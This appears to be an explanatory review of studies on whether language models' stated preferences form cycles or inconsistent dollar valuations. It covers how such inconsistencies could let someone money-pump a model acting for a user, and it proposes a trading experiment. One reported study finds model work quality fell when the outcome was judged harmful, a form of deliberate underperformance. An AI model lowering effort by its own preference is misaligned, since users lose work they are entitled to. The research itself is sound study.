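Researchers usually look for cycles by asking a language model to choose between many pairs of options and checking whether its answers are consistent. The first large study of this kind found very few cycles in the biggest models. Studies from 2026 found more problems, but many are not cycles. Sometimes a model changes its answer when the options are reordered or gives inconsistent dollar amounts.

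### A list of 500 events

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models on 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each question described two events, and the model had to reply "A" or "B" for the one it preferred. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question several times, with the events in both orders, and used the share of answers for each event as the model's probability of choosing it. The 500 events form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers saved money by having a program pick the most informative ones, mainly pairs of events that the model seemed to value about equally and had seldom compared with others.

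They then drew groups of three events at random and checked whether the model's preferences among them formed a cycle. The share of groups with cycles fell steeply as models scored higher on MMLU, a multi-subject academic exam, and was below 1 percent for the largest models. Choosing at random within each pair would produce a cycle in 25 percent of groups, because two of the eight possible combinations of preferences are cycles. *AI Revealed Preferences* found a similar trend with its Quora questions.

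Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether a utility function could reproduce the choices. They assumed that the value of an event X varies from one answer to the next along a bell curve with mean μ(X) and variance σ²(X), and that the model chooses whichever event has the higher value at that moment. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve, then:

P(X over Y) = Φ((μ(X) − μ(Y)) / √(σ²(X) + σ²(Y)))

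If choices fit this formula perfectly, they satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, because μ gives each event a single number. The formula correctly predicted more of the held-out choices as the models got larger. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the fitted values stayed similar across seven languages, across different wordings and labels, and when prompts began with a long passage of software code.

This is good evidence that large models don't answer such questions arbitrarily. But cycles are most likely among options that are close in value, and three events drawn from such a varied list will rarely all be close. Tversky found fewer cycles in people's choices when he widened the gaps between his gambles.

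The 500 events form about 20.7 million groups of three, so even a 1 percent rate of cycles would leave about 207,000 for an exploiter to find. Somebody with a copy of the model could search for them, but most would be useless for a money pump because they involve events that nobody can offer in a trade, such as an asteroid strike.

The study is weaker evidence about completeness. Larger models chose more decisively, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as a sign that the models' preferences are becoming more complete. But a model that has to answer "A" or "B" must pick one even if it has a preferential gap between them. To detect a gap, a researcher would have to test small changes to the options.

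### Investment portfolios

Buchanan and Foster used options more like the job contracts, with two features that can favor different choices. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios without reasoning first. Each portfolio had an expected return of 2 to 18 percent and a standard deviation, which measures how much the return varies, of 10 to 55 percent. The transitivity test used 1,080 prompts to present every pair from 180 groups of three portfolios in both orders.

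The researchers scored a group only if two of the model's preferences formed a chain, such as X over Y and Y over Z, and then checked whether the model preferred X to Z. Every failure is a cycle. A model that chose at random would fail half the time, rather than the quarter expected across all groups, because the test leaves out groups in which no cycle is possible.

GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B had perfect scores, and seven other models scored between 0.957 and 0.994. Buchanan and Foster's results table gives Claude 4.5 Haiku 0.857, which would mean a cycle in one of every seven groups scored, but their text gives 0.957 as the lowest score of any model. They had to estimate the Claude models' preferences from repeated answers, so sampling error could account for some of these cycles if the portfolios were close in value.

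Buchanan and Foster corrected for the order of the options before calculating these scores, so the scores don't show how often a model's choices would cycle if the options were presented in only one order. When offered two identical portfolios, nine of the twelve models put an average of more than 95 percent of the probability on one of the labels. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless, because the model gets the same portfolio whichever label it picks. But they also found the bias when the options were nearly identical, and there it could lead a model to accept something slightly worse.

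Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the original two also changed the odds between them. Buchanan and Foster measured this on a scale where 1 means no change. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.920, meaning the odds changed by a factor of about 1.2, and Gemma 4 scored 0.122, a factor of about 15. This compares choices from menus of different sizes, so it is not a cycle. The effect could still cost the job candidate money if adding a poor third contract made a model swap A for C on his behalf and removing it made the model swap back. Buchanan and Foster report that the strength of the preference changed but the ranking mostly did not, so this danger is greatest when the original options are close.

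### Moral violations

Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two short scenarios was morally worse. Each scenario described a violation of one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical well-being, so there were 21 pairs of principles to compare. They used six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in total.

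A single ranking fitted the majority choices in 36 of the 60 sets. The other 24 each contained at least one cycle, unless some choices were exactly tied. Only 8 sets met the stricter condition that the model follow one ranking with a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2.

Wasson and colleagues counted a whole set as a failure if any of its 35 groups of three formed a cycle, which helps explain why their failure rate was 40 percent and Mazeika and colleagues' was 1 percent. If each group had an independent 1 percent chance of a cycle, about 30 percent of sets would fail, and a 1.5 percent chance would be enough to produce the 40 percent. The true rate per group is probably higher than 1.5 percent, because the groups share choices and one odd answer can create several cycles in the same set. The models still did far better than chance, since only about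 one set in 416 would have passed if they had tossed a coin for every pair.

The order of the scenarios also had a large effect here. Reversing it changed whether a single ranking fitted the model's choices in 8 of the 30 combinations of model and severity, and changed either the ranking or the cycles in 26. In one of Grok's sets, the violation of physical care went from the worst of the seven to the second least bad.

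Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets. For four of the five models, the averaged choices fitted a single ranking, with violations of physical care first and violations of loyalty last. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets.

Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over both orders, so their method could have missed cycles that appear in only one.

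### Making one option better

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models respond sensibly when an option improves. If a model chooses contract A over contract C 70 percent of the time, it should choose A with a higher salary over C at least as often.

For each statement taken from Mazeika and colleagues' list, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote six variations, three with less of the feature that made the statement desirable or undesirable and three with more. The original and its variations formed a "ladder" of seven steps. GPT-5.5 then checked that each ladder was in the right order and that its steps changed only the intended feature. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed.

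Each model compared every step of a ladder with 30 fixed statements, 10 times in each order. This gave each of the seven steps a win rate against each fixed statement. For each ladder and fixed statement, the model passed the test if the win rate never fell as the ladder statement became more desirable. With 100 ladders and 30 fixed statements, each model took 3,000 tests. The table gives the share that each of three sizes of GPT-5.4 passed.

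| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning made all three models more consistent, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. Mini did better than the full model both with and without reasoning, so consistency did not simply increase with size. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models' values are.

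But a model can fail this test without having cyclic preferences. Suppose it chooses A over C 90 percent of the time but chooses A with a $20 raise over C only 85 percent of the time. If it also prefers A with the raise to A without it, these choices violate strong stochastic transitivity. Its majority choices are still transitive, with A with the raise first, then A without it, then C.

A cycle appears only if raising A moves its win rate against C from above one half to below it. The model would then prefer A to C, C to the raised A, and the raised A to A. GPT-5.4 Mini failed 25.7 percent of the tests with reasoning, so at most that share can contain a cycle of this kind, and the true share may be much lower.

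Random variation can also cause failures. If the true win rates at two neighbouring steps were 50 and 55 percent and all the answers were independent, the better step would still win fewer of its 20 comparisons than the worse one nearly a third of the time. Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which should reduce this variation. They also measured the overall trend because they recognised that the strict test is easy to fail.

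A model could also pass because it has a preferential gap. Its win rate might stay at 50 percent while the statement improved over several steps. The rate would never fall, but the model would be behaving like the undecided candidate, for whom an extra $20 does not settle the choice between A and C.

### Dollar amounts that do not add up

A program that books travel for someone may need to know how much the person would pay for a better flight, as well as which flight the person prefers. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a user's preferences and asked for dollar amounts. For some questions, the models had to state the most the user would pay for a single flight, apartment or hotel room. For others, they saw two offers with prices and had to state how much the second price would have to change to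 make the user indifferent between the two.

If a single utility function lies behind the answers, they should agree in two ways:

- The amount for switching from X to Z should equal the amount for switching from X to Y plus the amount for switching from Y to Z.
- The difference between the most the user would pay for X and for Z, adjusted for the listed prices, should equal the amount the model gives when it compares the two offers directly.

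Ford and colleagues gave each item whatever dollar value made all the answers fit best, and then measured how far the average answers were from this fit. If Q is the number of questions, Y(c) is the average answer to question c, and m(c) is the answer that the best-fitting values imply, then:

Error = √(Σ (Y(c) − m(c))² / Q)

With enough repetitions, random variation between answers averages out, and any remaining error is a lasting disagreement. They found large disagreements of this kind, especially between the two types of question, and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the models' answers.

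A model's estimates of what someone would pay can conflict even when the ranking is transitive. Suppose a model acts for a candidate who ranks contract A above B and B above C. It estimates that he would pay up to $300 to move from C to B, $300 to move from B to A, and $400 to move from C to A. The dean can charge almost $300 for each of the first two moves, then pay him slightly more than $400 to trade A back for C. The candidate has C again and has lost almost $200. The estimates produce a cycle among combinations of contracts and money, though not among the contracts alone.

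Ford and colleagues' test assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the user. People who care more about money after spending a lot could fail the test without being inconsistent. That may matter for an expensive apartment, but it is a less plausible explanation for large disagreements about a hotel room.

### Why the studies reach different conclusions

The five studies use different definitions of failure, and only the first three in the table count cycles directly.

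| Study | What the model compares | What counts as a failure | Is it a cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Three events from a varied list | Preferences that form a loop | Yes |
| Buchanan and Foster | Three portfolios | Preferences that form a loop | Yes |
| Wasson and colleagues | Seven moral violations | No ranking fits all 21 majority choices | Yes, at least one |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Versions of one statement with a fixed alternative | A better version wins less often | Only if the win rate crosses one half |
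| Ford and colleagues | Flights, apartments or hotel rooms | No set of dollar values fits the answers | Not necessarily among the items alone |

The results disagree partly because some tests are more demanding than others. To rank three options, a model only needs to get the direction of each preference right. The ladders also test whether the strength of its preferences changes in the right direction, and the dollar questions require exact amounts. A model could therefore do very well on Buchanan and Foster's transitivity test and badly on Ford and colleagues' test without the results contradicting each other.

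The studies also differed in whether the model could reason before answering. Buchanan and Foster, like Wasson and colleagues, recorded a single token, before the model could reason. The improvement in the ladder test suggests that such methods underestimate how consistent a model would be if it could reason first. Ajayi and colleagues did not count cycles separately, so the improvement doesn't show that reasoning removes them.

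The studies also disagree about the effect of model size. Mazeika and colleagues' trend covers models from very weak ones to the strongest of early 2025, and a weak model may produce cycles because it doesn't understand the options. Among models that understand them well, size may matter less than training. This would fit the GPT-5.4 results, but three models from one family are too few to establish it.

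Some of the questions were not about the model's own preferences. Wasson and colleagues asked which act was worse, so a cycle in their data is closer to Rachels's cycle of better and worse outcomes than to a preference for one contract over another. Ford and colleagues asked about a user, and a model may give inconsistent amounts because it interprets the user's description differently each time, which would make the inconsistency a poor estimate of someone else's preferences rather than an irrational preference. But if a model trades on these estimates, the user loses the same amount of money whether the inconsistency comes from poor estimates or irrational preferences.

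### Whether stated preferences affect behaviour

In all five studies, the models answered questions, and nothing depended on their answers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether preferences measured this way influence how well a model works. They first had seven models choose between outcomes of four kinds: saving lives that differed by religion, saving lives that differed by nationality, saving lives that differed by animal species, and political policies. They then fitted the same kind of utility function as Mazeika and colleagues.

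The fitted values predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and at least 0.889 for every model and type of outcome. Accuracy does not directly measure how often choices form cycles, but if the wrong predictions were spread at random, about 5 percent of groups of three options would contain a cycle. Errors usually involve options that are close in value, which makes cycles less common, and the models also passed Zhou and Ackerman's checks for transitivity.

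Next, each model wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. This outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language model judges compared the two entries without knowing which outcome went with which entry.

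If the preferences worked as incentives, the entries written for preferred outcomes should have been better. In Zhou and Ackerman's 8,400 comparisons, those entries won 51.2 percent of the time, excluding ties (95 percent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

| Difference between the two prompts | Win rate of the first | Reliable improvements |
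|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Appeal for a strong effort or no appeal | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% | Quality fell overall |

These comparisons make the main result more convincing. The models could produce better work when prompted to, and the judges could recognise it. The lower quality for harmful outcomes also suggests that the models did not ignore what the sponsor would fund.

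Accepting a trade resembles answering a questionnaire more than writing an essay does, so Zhou and Ackerman's result does not show that a model with a stated cycle would refuse the dean's offers. They mention a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and some of their refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 percent of the time. Stated preferences therefore seem to predict other choices to some degree but hardly predict effort.

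A money pump would be unreliable even if a model's stated preferences predicted its single choices fairly well. If a model with a stated cycle accepted each of the three corresponding trades with a probability of 80 percent, independently of the others, it would complete the cycle only about half the time. A model with no stated cycle might also lose money, because its choices depend on the order of the options or because the amounts it would pay or accept are inconsistent. A stated cycle is therefore a reason to test a model's trades, but it doesn't reliably predict the result.

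### Experiments with actual trades

A limited search of research papers found no experiment that offers a language model the trades of a money pump, though one may exist. The closest is the Dominion card experiment, in which Lucassen and colleagues asked models whether they wanted to remove a cycle but offered them no trades. Buchanan and Foster warn that someone could use a model's cycles to take money from the person it acts for, but they did not try it.

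A direct test could borrow from the experiments in which economists tried to pump people with inconsistent prices. The researcher would first find three options among which a model's choices cycle in both presentation orders, then give the model one of the options, a budget, and offers to trade. The model should have some use for the money, such as a later purchase for the same user, because otherwise a small payment might not make an option any worse by the model's standards.

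Since a model can complete some rounds by chance, the researcher should also make the offers in the opposite direction and compare the results. A model that randomly picked one of three rankings for each offer would complete about 30 percent of rounds in one direction and 4 percent in the other. A hundred attempts in each direction would be enough to detect a difference that large.

Running both the standard pump and the Upfront Money Pump, with all the offers listed in advance, would also help show whether the model chooses myopically or by backward induction. The researcher could then repeat the test with each offer in a separate conversation, so the model can't see its earlier trades.

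A model has probably read about money pumps during training, so in an experiment it might refuse the last trade because it recognises the example rather than because of how it normally chooses. The money pump would be harder to recognise if the offers were part of ordinary work, such as a series of changes to a hotel booking, each for a small fee.
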